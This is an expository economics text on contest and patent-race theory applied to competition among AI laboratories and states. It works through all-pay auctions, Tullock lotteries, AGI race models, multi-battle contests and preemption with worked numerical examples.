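The same arithmetic could apply to an AI race if a government barred the leading laboratory from competing, although nobody collects the bids in such a race. The other laboratories might increase their spending enough to raise the total, or the total might fall, depending on how decisive spending is and how evenly matched those laboratories are.

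### Who can expect a profit?

In the all-pay auction between A and B, A expects a profit of 50 and B expects none. *All‐Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009) extended this result to rivals who differ in their costs, earlier investments and attitudes to risk, and to contests with several identical prizes.

Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and the more capable model wins. The weaker laboratory would never spend more than 100, and Siegel calls the capability it could buy with that budget its reach. If the stronger laboratory could get to the same level for 60, it could guarantee a win by going slightly further and keep about 40. Siegel proves that its expected profit in equilibrium is exactly 40, even though it usually spends less than 60 and sometimes loses. The weaker laboratory's expected profit is zero, so the two together keep 40 of the prize's value and spend 60 on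 average.

If there are several prizes, the strongest contestant who would miss out sets the level the others have to beat. Suppose three firms value a prize at 100, 80 and 50, and each can win only one. With a single prize, the strongest firm expects a profit of 20 and the others expect none. With two prizes, the expected profits are 50, 30 and zero. Barring exact ties, the number of contestants who expect a profit equals the number of prizes. If AI has room for only one dominant company, then at most one laboratory can expect to make money from an all-pay race, however many take part.

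A more valuable prize can make the leader worse off. If the value of winning rises from 100 to 110 for A and from 50 to 90 for B, A's expected profit falls from 50 to 20.

If the ranking of contestants by cost is the same at every level of performance, at most one more contestant takes part than there are prizes. But the ranking can change with the level of performance. A laboratory might have a head start from earlier work but find further progress very expensive. Siegel shows that a contestant like this may compete alongside two stronger ones, even though its expected profit is zero. If the head start is large enough, no one else finds it worth trying to catch up, and there is an equilibrium in which no one spends anything.

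### A model of an AGI race

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model to study which teams would enter a race to AGI. They call it an all-pay contest, but they mean only that losers have to pay too. The highest spender doesn't always win. If team i spends xᵢ and its rival spends xⱼ, team i's chance of winning is:

pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

Here a is the highest chance of success the team could have with its technology, and b is the difficulty of the research. These two terms make it possible that nobody succeeds.

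Naudé and Dimitri make the unusual assumption that each team tries to maximize its chance of winning, limited only by the need to avoid an expected loss. Each team therefore keeps investing until its expected profit is zero. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c, this happens when the two teams' combined investment reaches a/c − b, which they call the team's competition coefficient.

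Suppose the prize is worth 100, c is 1, and b is 10 for both teams, but a is 0.6 for team A and 0.5 for team B. A breaks even when combined investment is 50, so it will add more whenever the total is lower. B breaks even at 40 and loses money above that. In the only equilibrium, A invests 50 and B invests nothing, because B's first dollar would return only 83 cents on average. A has a 50 percent chance of reaching AGI, so it spends everything it expects to win even though it has no active rival.

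With more teams, the team with the highest coefficient is still the only one that takes part. If several teams tie exactly for the highest coefficient, they can divide the investment among themselves in any proportion.

This result depends heavily on the teams' goals. Naudé and Dimitri show that if the stronger team maximizes profit instead, the weaker one may enter. In the example, A then invests about 8 and B about 32. If both teams maximize profit, A invests about 15 and B about 10, for a total of half what A would have spent alone. Investing until expected profit is zero might describe a laboratory whose founders care mainly about building AGI first, but it is a less convincing description of a public company.

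Naudé and Dimitri also add an intermediate prize, for AI that is valuable but falls short of AGI. Suppose this prize is worth 25 and a team has at most a 40 percent chance of winning it. Partial success now makes up for some of the risk of failure, so A's investment rises from 50 to 60 and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 50 to about 51 percent. B's limit also rises, from 40 to 50, but B still stays out.

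Their policy advice starts from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which more competing teams made a disaster more likely. They want a small number of teams that invest heavily in quality, and make four proposals:

- Governments should offer second prizes for advanced AI that falls short of dominance.
- They should use public procurement to coordinate research and to require safety constraints. In the end, this could amount to nationalizing AGI.
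- They should tax the winner, at a rate that rises the more "unfriendly" its AGI is.
- They should change patent law to deal with inventions made by AI.

In the example, a tax of 50 percent would cut A's investment from 50 to 20, and a tax above about 83 percent would keep everyone out.

Some of these proposals conflict. The tax makes AGI less likely, while a second prize makes it more likely, and Naudé and Dimitri say this would make public control more urgent. They also suggest that second prizes could reduce the number of teams by raising the investment needed to compete. This doesn't follow from their model, in which the weaker teams already stay out without a second prize.

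Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of teams would probably never be very large, and thought there were about half a dozen serious contenders. They based this on the fact that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning, but acknowledged that this left out Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba.

This rough guess has held up fairly well. In 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are competing at or near the frontier in the United States. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have released strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are some months behind the American leaders. At least nine developers are therefore competing, which is more than half a dozen but still a small field. The patent data was a poor guide, since Google is the only one of those three companies among the nine.

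Taken literally, the model predicts that only one team will compete, or several that are exactly tied, yet nine developers of very different strength are in the race. One possible explanation is that there are several prizes instead of one. Chinese developers, for example, have a large home market that American laboratories can't easily serve. Some of the weaker laboratories may also be overconfident, or may be right that luck gives them a reasonable chance.

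A small field isn't good evidence for this model either, since high entry costs would also produce one. In the lottery with free entry, exactly nine equal firms would enter if the entry cost was between 1 and 1.2 percent of the prize. Open-weight models may be lowering that cost, because a new company can start from a free model instead of training its own. They may also shrink the prize, since it's hard to charge much for a model only slightly better than one a rival gives away.

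## How do winner-take-all stakes and the cost of losing change total spending?

In most of the examples so far, a losing firm gets nothing and loses only what it spent. Losing an AI race could be better or worse than that. A laboratory in second place might copy the winner and still earn a decent profit, while an established company might lose existing customers. A firm's spending depends on its stake, the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing, so the same prize can lead to very different total spending.

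### When losing pays and when it hurts

Suppose two equal firms compete in an all-pay auction where the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 40 however little it spent, perhaps by copying the winner. A firm that bids nothing is sure of at least 40, so the firms are competing for the other 60. Each is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 60, and together they spend 60 on average.

Now suppose the loser also loses 50 of its own. A firm that stays out still loses the 50, so it would pay up to 150 to win. Together the firms spend 150 on average, 50% more than the prize of 100.

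| What the loser gets | Stake | All-pay auction: expected total | All-pay auction: each firm's expected result | Lottery: total spending | Lottery: each firm's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| −50 | 150 | 150 | −50 | 75 | −12.5 |

Baye and colleagues proved that two rivals' combined spending never exceeds the prize on average, but their proof assumes that each rival can stay out without losing anything. If staying out means losing 50, the limit on average combined spending rises from the prize to the stake, which is the difference between winning and losing.

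In the bottom row, both firms would do better if neither raced. If they left the technology alone, each would get zero instead of −50. If they drew lots for it without spending anything, each would expect 25. But neither can stop alone, because the other could then win by spending almost nothing. In the lottery contest, the race leaves both firms worse off than if the technology had never been on offer only if losing costs more than a third of the prize.

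*Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments* (Siegel 2008) uses "valuation" to mean the stake, so the earlier results on unequal rivals also hold when stakes replace prizes.

A losing firm may recover some of its spending, for instance by selling its chips. Siegel shows that a contestant's expected profit is the same whatever fraction of its bid it recovers when it loses, as long as it doesn't recover all of it. If two equal firms compete for 100 and the loser recovers half its bid, the smaller loss leads both to bid higher, about 61 on average instead of 50. After the refund, they still spend an average of 100 between them. Losers in AI might not recover much anyway. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in the industry, puts the useful life of an AI chip at only one to three years.

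### Companies with a business to protect

Suppose two established companies each have a business worth 40, and the new technology will destroy the loser's business. The winner keeps its own business and gains 100. Each company's stake is therefore 140, and in an all-pay auction they spend 140 between them. The race adds 100 to their combined 80 and destroys 40, which leaves 140, and the spending uses up all of it. Each company expects to end with nothing.

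Total spending doesn't rise in this way if only one competitor has something to lose. Against a start-up with a stake of 100, the established company bids 50 on average and the start-up about 36. The total of about 86 is less than two start-ups would spend, because the start-up bids less when it knows its rival has more at stake. The established company expects to end with 40, the same amount it had before the technology arrived.

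In these examples, the new product adds to the old one. A new product may instead replace the old one, as an AI assistant might replace a search engine. A search company that builds the assistant then gains 100 but gives up 40. If nobody else was going to build one, the company gains only 60 by going ahead, so it has less reason to invest than a newcomer does. If a rival is certain to build one anyway, the 40 is already lost and the company's stake is the full 100. The belief that somebody will build transformative AI regardless can therefore raise spending even if the technology is worth no more than before.

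Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* finds that free entry into a patent race eliminates the incumbent's reluctance to invest. If outsiders keep entering until entry is no longer profitable, the old product will disappear at about the same time whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent in Etro's model can also commit to an investment before the outsiders choose theirs, which gives it a stronger incentive to invest than any of them has.

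How much an incumbent has to lose also depends on whether it can buy what the winner has. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had argued that a monopolist would outspend more efficient rivals to get a patent first. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this holds only if nobody can sell the patent afterwards. If a sale is possible, the more efficient firm always wins the race, and one company then buys out the other. Large cloud companies have made arrangements of roughly this kind, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. If a cloud company fails to build the best model but can sell the winner's model to its own customers, it loses only the share of the profit that the winner can demand, rather than its whole business.

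### States that fear a rival's power

For a government, the cost of losing may matter more than the prize. Two states might each want the most powerful AI only so that the other won't have it. If winning is worth 0 and losing costs 100, the stake is still 100, so in an all-pay auction they spend 100 between them. The dissipation rate is undefined here because it divides spending by a prize of zero. Each state expects to end up 100 worse off than if neither had raced.

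The fear of losing has some basis. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for an Austrian research institute, reports that a 20-person targeting cell using the Pentagon's Maven system matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. But that advantage came from adopting AI, and an army with a slightly weaker model might get most of it.

A larger prize and a larger penalty for losing raise spending in the same way, so spending alone doesn't reveal how large the prize is. Two rivals who together spend 150 might be competing for a prize worth 150, for a prize worth 100 with a penalty of 50 for losing, or only to avoid a penalty of 150.

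### Several winners

In an all-pay auction between equal AI firms, having room for several successful companies reduces total spending only if there is room for all of them. Suppose three firms compete for two prizes of 50. A firm that bids nothing is sure to miss out, so it earns nothing. In equilibrium, every bid a firm might make has the same expected profit, so all three firms expect zero profit and together spend the full 100 on average. But if there are three prizes of 33.3, a firm can bid nothing and still get one, so nobody spends anything.

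The general rule for equal rivals is that each can have the smallest prize for free. Total spending equals the sum of the prizes minus what all the firms would get if each took the smallest one. For three firms, this gives:

| Prizes for first, second and third place | All-pay auction: expected total | Lottery: total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 100 | 41.7 |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
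| 100, 40, 0 | 140 | 73.3 |
| 100, 40, 40 | 60 | 40 |

A payment of 40 to one loser raises total spending because the firms then also compete for second place. The same payment to both losers reduces total spending. The intermediate prize in Naudé and Dimitri's model, which a team has to earn through research, raised investment for a similar reason. So compensating losers would reduce total spending only if even the weakest contestant were sure to receive the payment.

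Clark and Riis, and separately Barut and Kovenock, studied all-pay competition for several prizes in 1998. Clark and Riis claimed to have found the only equilibrium, but Siegel later found and corrected a mistake in their proof.

When luck helps decide who wins, splitting the prize reduces total spending, and the reduction is larger when few firms compete. In the lottery columns, a draw weighted by spending picks the first winner, who then leaves, and another draw picks the next. Splitting one prize of 100 into two of 50 cuts total spending from 67 to 42 with three firms, but only from 90 to 84 with ten. In *A Multi-winner Nested Rent-Seeking Contest*, Clark and Riis (1996) prove that total spending approaches the full value of the prizes as the number of firms grows.

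In laboratory experiments, people respond more to the number of prizes than all-pay theory predicts. Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016), in *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, had 138 students play 40 rounds each. Theory predicts that total spending will equal 100 percent of the prize value in all three versions of the experiment. Three bidders competing for one prize spent 128 percent, and six bidders competing for two prizes spent 133 percent, but three bidders competing for two prizes spent only 77 percent. Very few bidders in that last version made the high bids that the theory requires. Each version had only three sessions, but the gap in spending between versions was large. With at least nine developers at or near the frontier and perhaps a handful of dominant positions, AI looks more like the versions in which people overspent.

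The prizes also affect how capable a model firms get for their money. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) find that more unequal prizes always reduce effort when each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose it costs four times as much to make a model twice as capable. Three firms in an all-pay auction spend 100 in total whether they compete for one prize of 100 or two of 50, but with two prizes their models are about 11 percent more capable on average. The best of the three models is still more capable with a single prize, because the winner tends to spend more.

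### Why a Tullock contest needs no single winner

Tullock's formula can also describe market shares, so the contest needn't have a winner. If two firms share profits of 100 in proportion to their spending, each spends 25, as in the lottery, and is certain to keep 25 after subtracting its spending. A risk-neutral firm is indifferent between this and the lottery, where it keeps 25 on average.

The prospect that several AI companies will survive doesn't by itself reduce the spending that a Tullock contest predicts. That spending depends on r, which governs how much market share a company can gain by outspending its rivals. At r = 2, two equal firms would spend everything they expect to earn, even though both would survive.

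*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compared dividing a prize with awarding all of it by a weighted draw, using the same subjects. As in other experiments of this kind, subjects put in less effort when they divided the prize, although they usually still overspent. Dividing it also made their choices depend less on how much they enjoyed winning or disliked risk. In both versions, they put in less effort than in a contest where the best performer took everything.

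### Could one leader pull away for good?

Whether AI will be winner-take-all depends largely on whether a lead in AI tends to grow or shrink. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, models two rival blocs of countries, one leading and one following, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

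These gaps affect one another. Better AI is easier to put to use, and wider use generates data and experience that improve the AI. A richer bloc can also afford more chips. Working against the leader are copying, the spread of knowledge and the follower's own investment. In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful, call the technology gap x and the deployment gap z. Once any initial head start has faded, they change according to:

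change in x = ax + bz

change in z = cx + dz

Here b is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and c is how strongly better technology widens use. The terms a and d describe how each gap would change by itself, and each is negative if its gap would shrink. A lead shrinks toward zero if a + d < 0 and ad > bc.

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If b and c are both 0.1, the lead fades because bc (0.01) is less than ad (0.04). If b and c are both 0.3, bc is 0.09 and the lead keeps growing, even though each gap would close on its own. If a is positive, because better AI speeds up AI research, the lead always grows, since Sytsma assumes d is negative.

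A hardware shortage can end up protecting the leader's position. It slows the leader's deployment at first, but a leader that invests its extra income in chips and data centres can then expand faster than the follower can afford to.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Depending on these settings, the blocs converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs, and the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent. In the remaining runs the gap grew much more slowly. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

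These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't estimate how likely dominance is. The parameter a ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, so research was self-accelerating in about five runs out of eight, or roughly 2,500. About 78 percent of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500, more than half of which converged. The feedback between technology and deployment wasn't based on real data either, and it ranged from none to very strong.

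Most of the case for permanent dominance therefore rests on self-accelerating research, especially on whether the leader keeps the benefits. To set the upper limit for a, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying and the spread of ideas. If followers could copy everything the leader's faster research produced, that term would be zero. In the model, the pull towards convergence also stays equally strong however wide the gap becomes. If followers had more to copy as they fell further behind, the gap could become large but stable instead of growing without limit.

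The model also applies more to states than to companies. American AI could dominate the world economy while several American laboratories competed away most of the profit. The United States would then have won a contest with enormous stakes, though no single laboratory had.

### How long does a lead last?

So far, followers have kept up. Späth describes a consistent pattern in which openly available models catch up with the leading ones within months. This may not last, because leading companies are trying to stop rivals from reproducing their models cheaply. But copying becomes easier when laboratories publish their methods, which Gan's model includes as a possibility.

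A short lead makes each round of the race worth much less. Suppose the best model brings in an extra $20 billion a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a permanent lead is worth $200 billion today, while a six-month lead is worth about $10 billion. But if rivals compete for a new six-month lead every six months, the whole series is again worth about $200 billion, and they could spend that much over time. When rivals catch up quickly, the total falls only if this also cuts the $20 billion by limiting what the leader can charge. Quick catch-up does make losing one round far less serious, since the loser can compete in the next.

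A lag of a few months could also matter more if progress speeds up. Sytsma cites research suggesting that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that automated AI research could make it three to six times faster. At the recent pace, a follower six months behind has software half as efficient as the leader's. If progress were four times faster, the same lag would leave the follower's software only a sixteenth as efficient. Whether the lag would stay at six months is uncertain. Followers with access to similar AI could speed up too, unless the leader kept its best models to itself.

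Späth argues that the United States and China are in a race where coming first decides the outcome, while other countries can get all the AI they need without building leading models. That seems right about most countries, which have only a small stake in having the best model. The claim about the two leaders is harder to reconcile with the pattern of rapid catching up. If a delay of a few months does so little harm, coming second also does a great power little harm, unless it falls behind just as the lead starts to grow by itself.

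### Can customers switch?

A company can lose its technical lead and still keep its customers. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that the important competition is moving from models to applications, where businesses build AI into their daily work. A business may spend months on engineering, sign a multi-year contract and get security approval for one particular supplier. Its prompts, tests and training data may also suit that supplier's model. The paper compares this with Google's position in search, where users could change engines with one click but rarely did.

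If switching is this difficult, the prize goes to whoever signs up customers early, and a cheaper or better model that arrives a year later won't win many of them over. Companies then have a reason to spend heavily now, even if models become interchangeable. The paper calls this the most likely outcome, partly on the assumption that model capabilities would level off. Capabilities kept improving quickly in 2026, which weakens the argument. A business might keep its current supplier to avoid a little trouble, but probably not if a rival's model could do work that its current one couldn't.

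Businesses can also protect themselves. In the paper's more competitive scenario, common standards let a customer replace one company's model with another's. An application company that works with several models could even make the laboratories compete to supply it, and keep much of the profit for itself. The prize would still exist, but a laboratory wouldn't necessarily win it by building the best model.

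At present, then, AI looks more like a market that companies share and keep fighting over than a race with one permanent winner. It might still be rational for a company or government to spend as though everything were at stake. Suppose losing would normally cost a government 20, but there is also a 5 percent chance that the winner's lead becomes permanent and costs it a further 2,000. That chance adds 100 to the expected cost of losing, five times the ordinary loss. Whether the probability is 1 percent or 10 percent would then matter more than anything measurable about today's AI market.

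## What changes when the race unfolds over time?

The examples so far have mostly treated a race as a single decision, in which each firm picks a budget and then one of them wins. But a race to build transformative AI takes years, and in that time firms can watch each other and change their plans. Waiting delays the prize but makes the same system cheaper to build.

### A lottery with a clock

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) added a random finishing date. Each firm pays x once, at the start, for a discovery rate h(x), which is its chance per year of a breakthrough while nobody has had one. The first firm to make the discovery gets a prize worth V on that day.

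Write H for the sum of all the firms' discovery rates and ρ for the discount rate. The chance that the race is still open after t years is e^(−Ht), and a prize that arrives after t years is worth V·e^(−ρt) today. Multiplying these by firm i's discovery rate and adding up over all possible dates gives:

expected profit = V · h(xᵢ) / (ρ + H) − xᵢ

Without ρ, the fraction would be the firm's chance of being first. Adding ρ to the denominator discounts the prize for the delay before it is won.

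If the discovery rate is proportional to spending and firms don't mind waiting, so that ρ is zero, the formula becomes V times the firm's share of total spending, minus its own spending. This is Tullock's lottery with r = 1. Baye and Hoppe (2003) identified conditions under which patent races, and research tournaments in which the best idea wins, are strategically equivalent to Tullock's contest. Firms in equivalent games face the same incentives, so results from one model apply to the other. In a tournament, for example, if each $1 billion pays for one experiment and every experiment is equally likely to turn out best, a laboratory that runs 30 of the 50 experiments has a 60 percent chance of winning.

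When firms do mind waiting, the discount rate acts like an extra contestant that never reacts to the others. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, compares it to the house in a casino. If the prize is $100 billion, the discount rate is 5 percent, and each $1 billion of research adds one percentage point a year to a firm's discovery rate, the discount rate has the same effect as a contestant that always spends $5 billion. Two firms then spend $24.8 billion each, slightly less than the $25 billion each would spend in Tullock's lottery, and the average wait is two years. Of the $100 billion, the firms together spend about $50 billion, expect to keep about $41 billion, and lose about $9 billion to the delay.

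If the research is ten times harder, the firms spend only 31 in total and the average wait is 32 years. They expect a combined profit of 7, because the delay costs them 62. A low dissipation rate therefore doesn't imply high profits when success is far away.

In the easier case, a single firm with no rivals would still spend $17.4 billion, because it wants the prize soon. A lone contestant in Tullock's lottery would spend almost nothing. So a single firm would have spent roughly a third of the two rivals' total anyway, and the rivalry accounts for the rest.

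Loury finds that when at least two equal firms are racing, adding more makes each spend less but brings the discovery forward. In the example, five firms spend about $15 billion each, and the average wait falls to 1.3 years. Jensen shows that unequal firms can react differently. When a new rival enters or an existing one improves, a laboratory spends more if it has at least an even chance of beating everyone else, including the house, and spends less otherwise.

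Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) used a similar model to compare a market that anyone can enter with a planner who chooses the number and size of the research teams. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that the firms in their model grow to the efficient size only because they ignore their own effect on the industry's total discovery rate. Firms that account for this effect each do too little research. The market could have either too many firms or too few.

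### Spending that continues until somebody succeeds

Lee and Wilde (1980) changed Loury's model so that each firm chooses an annual budget and pays it until any firm makes the discovery. A firm with fast rivals expects to pay for fewer years, so a large annual budget is less of a burden. As a result, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, which looks like the opposite of Loury's result.

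The two results differ less than they appear to. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) works through a race of this type with a discount rate of 5 percent, in which doubling the pace of research quadruples its annual cost. The table scales that example to a prize of about $23 billion and extends it to other numbers of firms.

| Firms | Each spends per year | Average wait | Each spends over the whole race, on average | Total spending, on average |
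|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6 billion | 9.1 years | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 2 | $1.4 billion | 3.0 years | $4.2 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 5 | $2.1 billion | 1.0 year | $2.1 billion | $10.3 billion |

With five firms instead of two, each firm's annual budget is about 50 percent higher, but it spends about half as much over the whole race because the race ends much sooner. Vickers credits this point to Jennifer Reinganum. Total spending rises with the number of firms, as it does in Loury's model.

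AI companies pay for data centres mostly upfront, but they pay for salaries and rented computing until they succeed or stop. Vickers modelled research equipment and researchers' wages together and found that extra rivals could raise or lower spending on both. If annual AI budgets jump after a new rival appears, the companies may therefore be planning to spend a larger share of the prize, or to spend a similar amount faster.

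Rivalry costs the two firms in Doraszelski's example surprisingly little. If they cooperated, each would spend $0.36 billion a year instead of $1.4 billion, and the average wait for the prize would be almost six years instead of three. Their combined expected profit would rise only from $12.8 billion to $14.5 billion, because the longer wait would offset much of the savings.

Doraszelski's main result is that when copying is easy, each firm would rather let the other do the work. Suppose the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free, so that both firms get $23 billion. They each spend $0.26 billion a year and wait almost seven years on average, although they would earn more together if each spent $0.83 billion a year and they waited about four. In general, two firms spend more than is good for them jointly if losing is worse than still being in the race, and less if losing is better.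 Copying in AI takes months and costs money, so AI lies somewhere between these examples. Faster copying would move it closer to the one with free copying.

### When rivals can see who is ahead

In the models above, a firm's past work does not affect its chance of success. If nobody has succeeded after three years, every firm has the same chance of a breakthrough tomorrow as it had at the start. Vickers remarks that these are not really models of races, because in a race past effort matters.

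Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) model races in which firms have a distance to cover and can see each other's progress. In the simplest version, which involves no luck, once one firm is far enough ahead, the other gives up because the leader could still win profitably however much the laggard spent. The leader then slows to the pace it would choose without a rival.

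A firm needs a smaller lead if it values the prize more, cares less about delay or does research more efficiently. Harris and Vickers also found that a firm has an advantage if its main aim is to stop its rival from winning. A search company defending its existing business against a new AI product might be in this position.

Luck makes the trailing firm reduce its effort more gradually. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two battles. Each battle, which might be one generation of models, is a Tullock lottery with r = 1.

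| Score | Leader spends on the next battle | Laggard spends on the next battle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 0–0 | 16.4 each | 16.4 each | 32.8 |
| Leader ahead 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Level at 1–1 | 25 each | 25 each | 50 |

The middle row comes from working backward from the last battle. At one win each, that battle is an ordinary lottery for 100, so each firm spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. A firm that leads 1–0 gets 100 if it wins the next battle and a position worth 25 if it loses, so its stake is 75. The laggard gets the position worth 25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is 25. It therefore spends a third as much as the leader, which lets the leader spend a little less too. After winning the first battle, a firm has an 87.5 percent chance of taking the prize.

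Vickers finds the same pattern in more general races. Effort is highest when the firms are close together, especially near the finish, and falls sharply once one pulls ahead. By this reasoning, two AI laboratories with nearly equal scores on public benchmarks should spend more than two whose scores are far apart.

Laggards don't always give way to the leader. Doraszelski (2003) describes the race to sequence the human genome, in which Celera Genomics started well behind the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster in 1999, but by Doraszelski's account Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000. Earlier models could not explain this because their laggards either ignored the gap or gave way to the leader.

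Leaders may not slow down either if they earn money during the race. In *Technology Ladders and R&D in Dynamic Cournot Markets*, firms compete for customers while they do research to lower their costs, and the market leaders tend to invest more than the others. AI laboratories sell each generation of models, so a leading one has more revenue to protect and more money to invest. Vickers studied a series of patent races between two firms that also compete for customers. Intense competition for customers could make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition could lead the firms to overtake each other repeatedly. Fierce price competition probably favors the leader because evenly matched firms earn little under it, so the laggard would gain less by catching up than the leader would lose.

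### Can a race with many rounds use up the whole prize?

In the best-of-three example, the firms together spend 64 percent of the prize on average, compared with 50 percent in a single lottery. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that the total stays below 100 percent, however many battles are added, if the contest can end after a finite number of battles.

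The theorem covers two risk-neutral players who value the prize equally and see the result of each battle before the next one begins. Spending affects only the current battle, and luck must matter enough in each one, which under Tullock's formula means r can be at most 1. The rules for winning overall can take almost any form, including a tug-of-war that could go on forever.

The intuition comes from working backwards from the end of the contest. In a lottery battle, the player with more at stake expects to keep at least a quarter of that stake after subtracting its effort. On the shortest route to the end of the contest, the winner finishes with the whole prize. One battle earlier, the two players must together expect to keep at least a quarter of it, and two battles earlier at least a sixteenth. This minimum share shrinks with each step back, but it stays above zero for any finite number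 of steps.

That guarantee is very weak for long contests. If the shortest route has ten battles, it protects only about a millionth of the prize. Deng and colleagues therefore also studied what happens as contests get longer, and found that this depends on how long an early win keeps its value.

In a best-of-three or best-of-five series, an early win is permanent and counts as much as a later one. In a tug-of-war, the other side has to win an extra battle to cancel an early win. Deng and colleagues call such contests exchangeable, because the order of wins and losses doesn't matter. A lucky early win discourages the laggard for the rest of the contest, so total spending stays below a fixed limit that is less than the value of the prize, however long the contest is.

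The result changes if a player has to win several battles in a row, because one loss then wipes out the whole lead. The table shows average total spending as a share of the prize when every battle is a lottery with r = 1.

| Wins needed | Wins count in any order | Wins must come in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 3 | 64% | 78% |
| Very many | Limited to less than 100% | Close to 100% |

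Deng and colleagues prove more generally that players spend almost the full value of the prize if and only if the lead is almost certain to change hands and the trailing player's expected payoff is close to zero. Each player then expects to be in a position worth almost nothing at some point before the contest ends. Because the prize comes only at the end, an earlier lead can't be worth much either.

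One example from Deng and colleagues resembles a technology market. The leader has a large advantage over its challenger, but from time to time a shock makes the two compete for the lead again. Whoever leads after the last round gets the prize. If there are enough rounds, even a strong leader will almost certainly lose its position at some point, and the two firms spend nearly everything. Deng and colleagues mention Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster, which all lost dominant positions when the technology changed.

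Successive generations of AI models could fit either pattern. If a laboratory's data, customers and revenue help it build the next model, its early wins keep their value and discourage its rivals. If new training methods regularly make old advantages obsolete, laboratories that are behind have a reason to keep spending.

The limit on luck matters too. If the bigger spender wins every battle for certain, the deciding battle of a best-of-three series is an all-pay auction in which both firms expect to earn nothing. A firm that is behind therefore gains nothing by drawing level, so it stops spending, and the leader wins the second battle almost for free. This makes the first battle worth the full 100, and the firms together spend an average of 100 on it. So the theorem doesn't rule out full dissipation in AI. If computing power settled every round, rational laboratories could spend the whole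 prize on the first one, and low spending in later rounds would be poor evidence of how much they had already spent.

Real races may also lack some features that discourage laggards. Deng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prizes for winning individual battles and uncertainty about costs help keep effort up. In another study, a player who has fallen behind may fight much harder than the leader if losing carries a severe penalty. A government that fears a rival's permanent dominance could behave like this, even with a poor chance of catching up. Deng and colleagues' own results are for two players, and they only conjecture that similar results hold for more players.

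### Progress that rivals can't see

Laboratories publish benchmark scores for the models they release, but they can keep other models secret. If they don't know who is ahead, the laggard won't give up and the leader won't slow down.

In the best-of-three example, suppose that neither firm learns the result of any battle until all three are over. A battle matters only if the firms split the other two, which happens half the time, so each battle is worth 50 to each firm. Each firm spends 12.5 on every battle, for a combined total of 75, compared with an average of 64 when they see each result. This case is extreme because a real laboratory knows how well its own models work, but it shows how secrecy can raise spending by removing discouragement.

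A laboratory with a large lead may therefore want to show it, while one that has fallen behind may prefer that its rivals not know its position. But announcing a strong result can help rivals copy it. Hopenhayn and Squintani study races in which a firm that makes a basic discovery can either disclose and patent it or keep it secret while working on what comes next. Secrecy gives the firm more time to build on the discovery but risks letting a rival patent it first. Stronger patents could lead to earlier or later disclosure, depending on whether they add more to the value of a patent today or to the value of waiting.

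AI laboratories face a similar choice between releasing a model and holding it back when they can use it privately to help build its successor. Patents matter less to them than customers and revenue, so the main risk of waiting is that a rival might release a comparable model first. When laboratories hold models back, public scores can be a poor guide to the true gap between them, and theoretical models that assume all competitors can see everything will fit less well.

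### Moving too early

Firms can also lose the value of a prize by acting too soon, a problem Yoram Barzel described in 1968. If a technology becomes cheaper to develop every year, a firm with no rivals will wait for the cost to fall, but a firm with rivals will move earlier than would otherwise be profitable in order to arrive before them. Economists call this **preemption**.

Suppose a technology is worth a lump sum V of $100 billion to the first firm that builds it. The discount rate is 5 percent and the cost of building it falls continuously at a rate of 35 percent a year, so it halves about every two years. If a lone firm waits t years, its profit in today's money is:

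value today = e^(−0.05t) · (V − cost at time t)

Waiting a little longer saves 35 percent of the cost per year, but it also delays a profit of V minus the cost, which loses 5 percent of that profit per year. The firm should move when these are equal:

0.35 · cost = 0.05 · (V − cost)

This gives a cost of V/8, or $12.5 billion. The lone firm waits until then and makes a profit of $87.5 billion.

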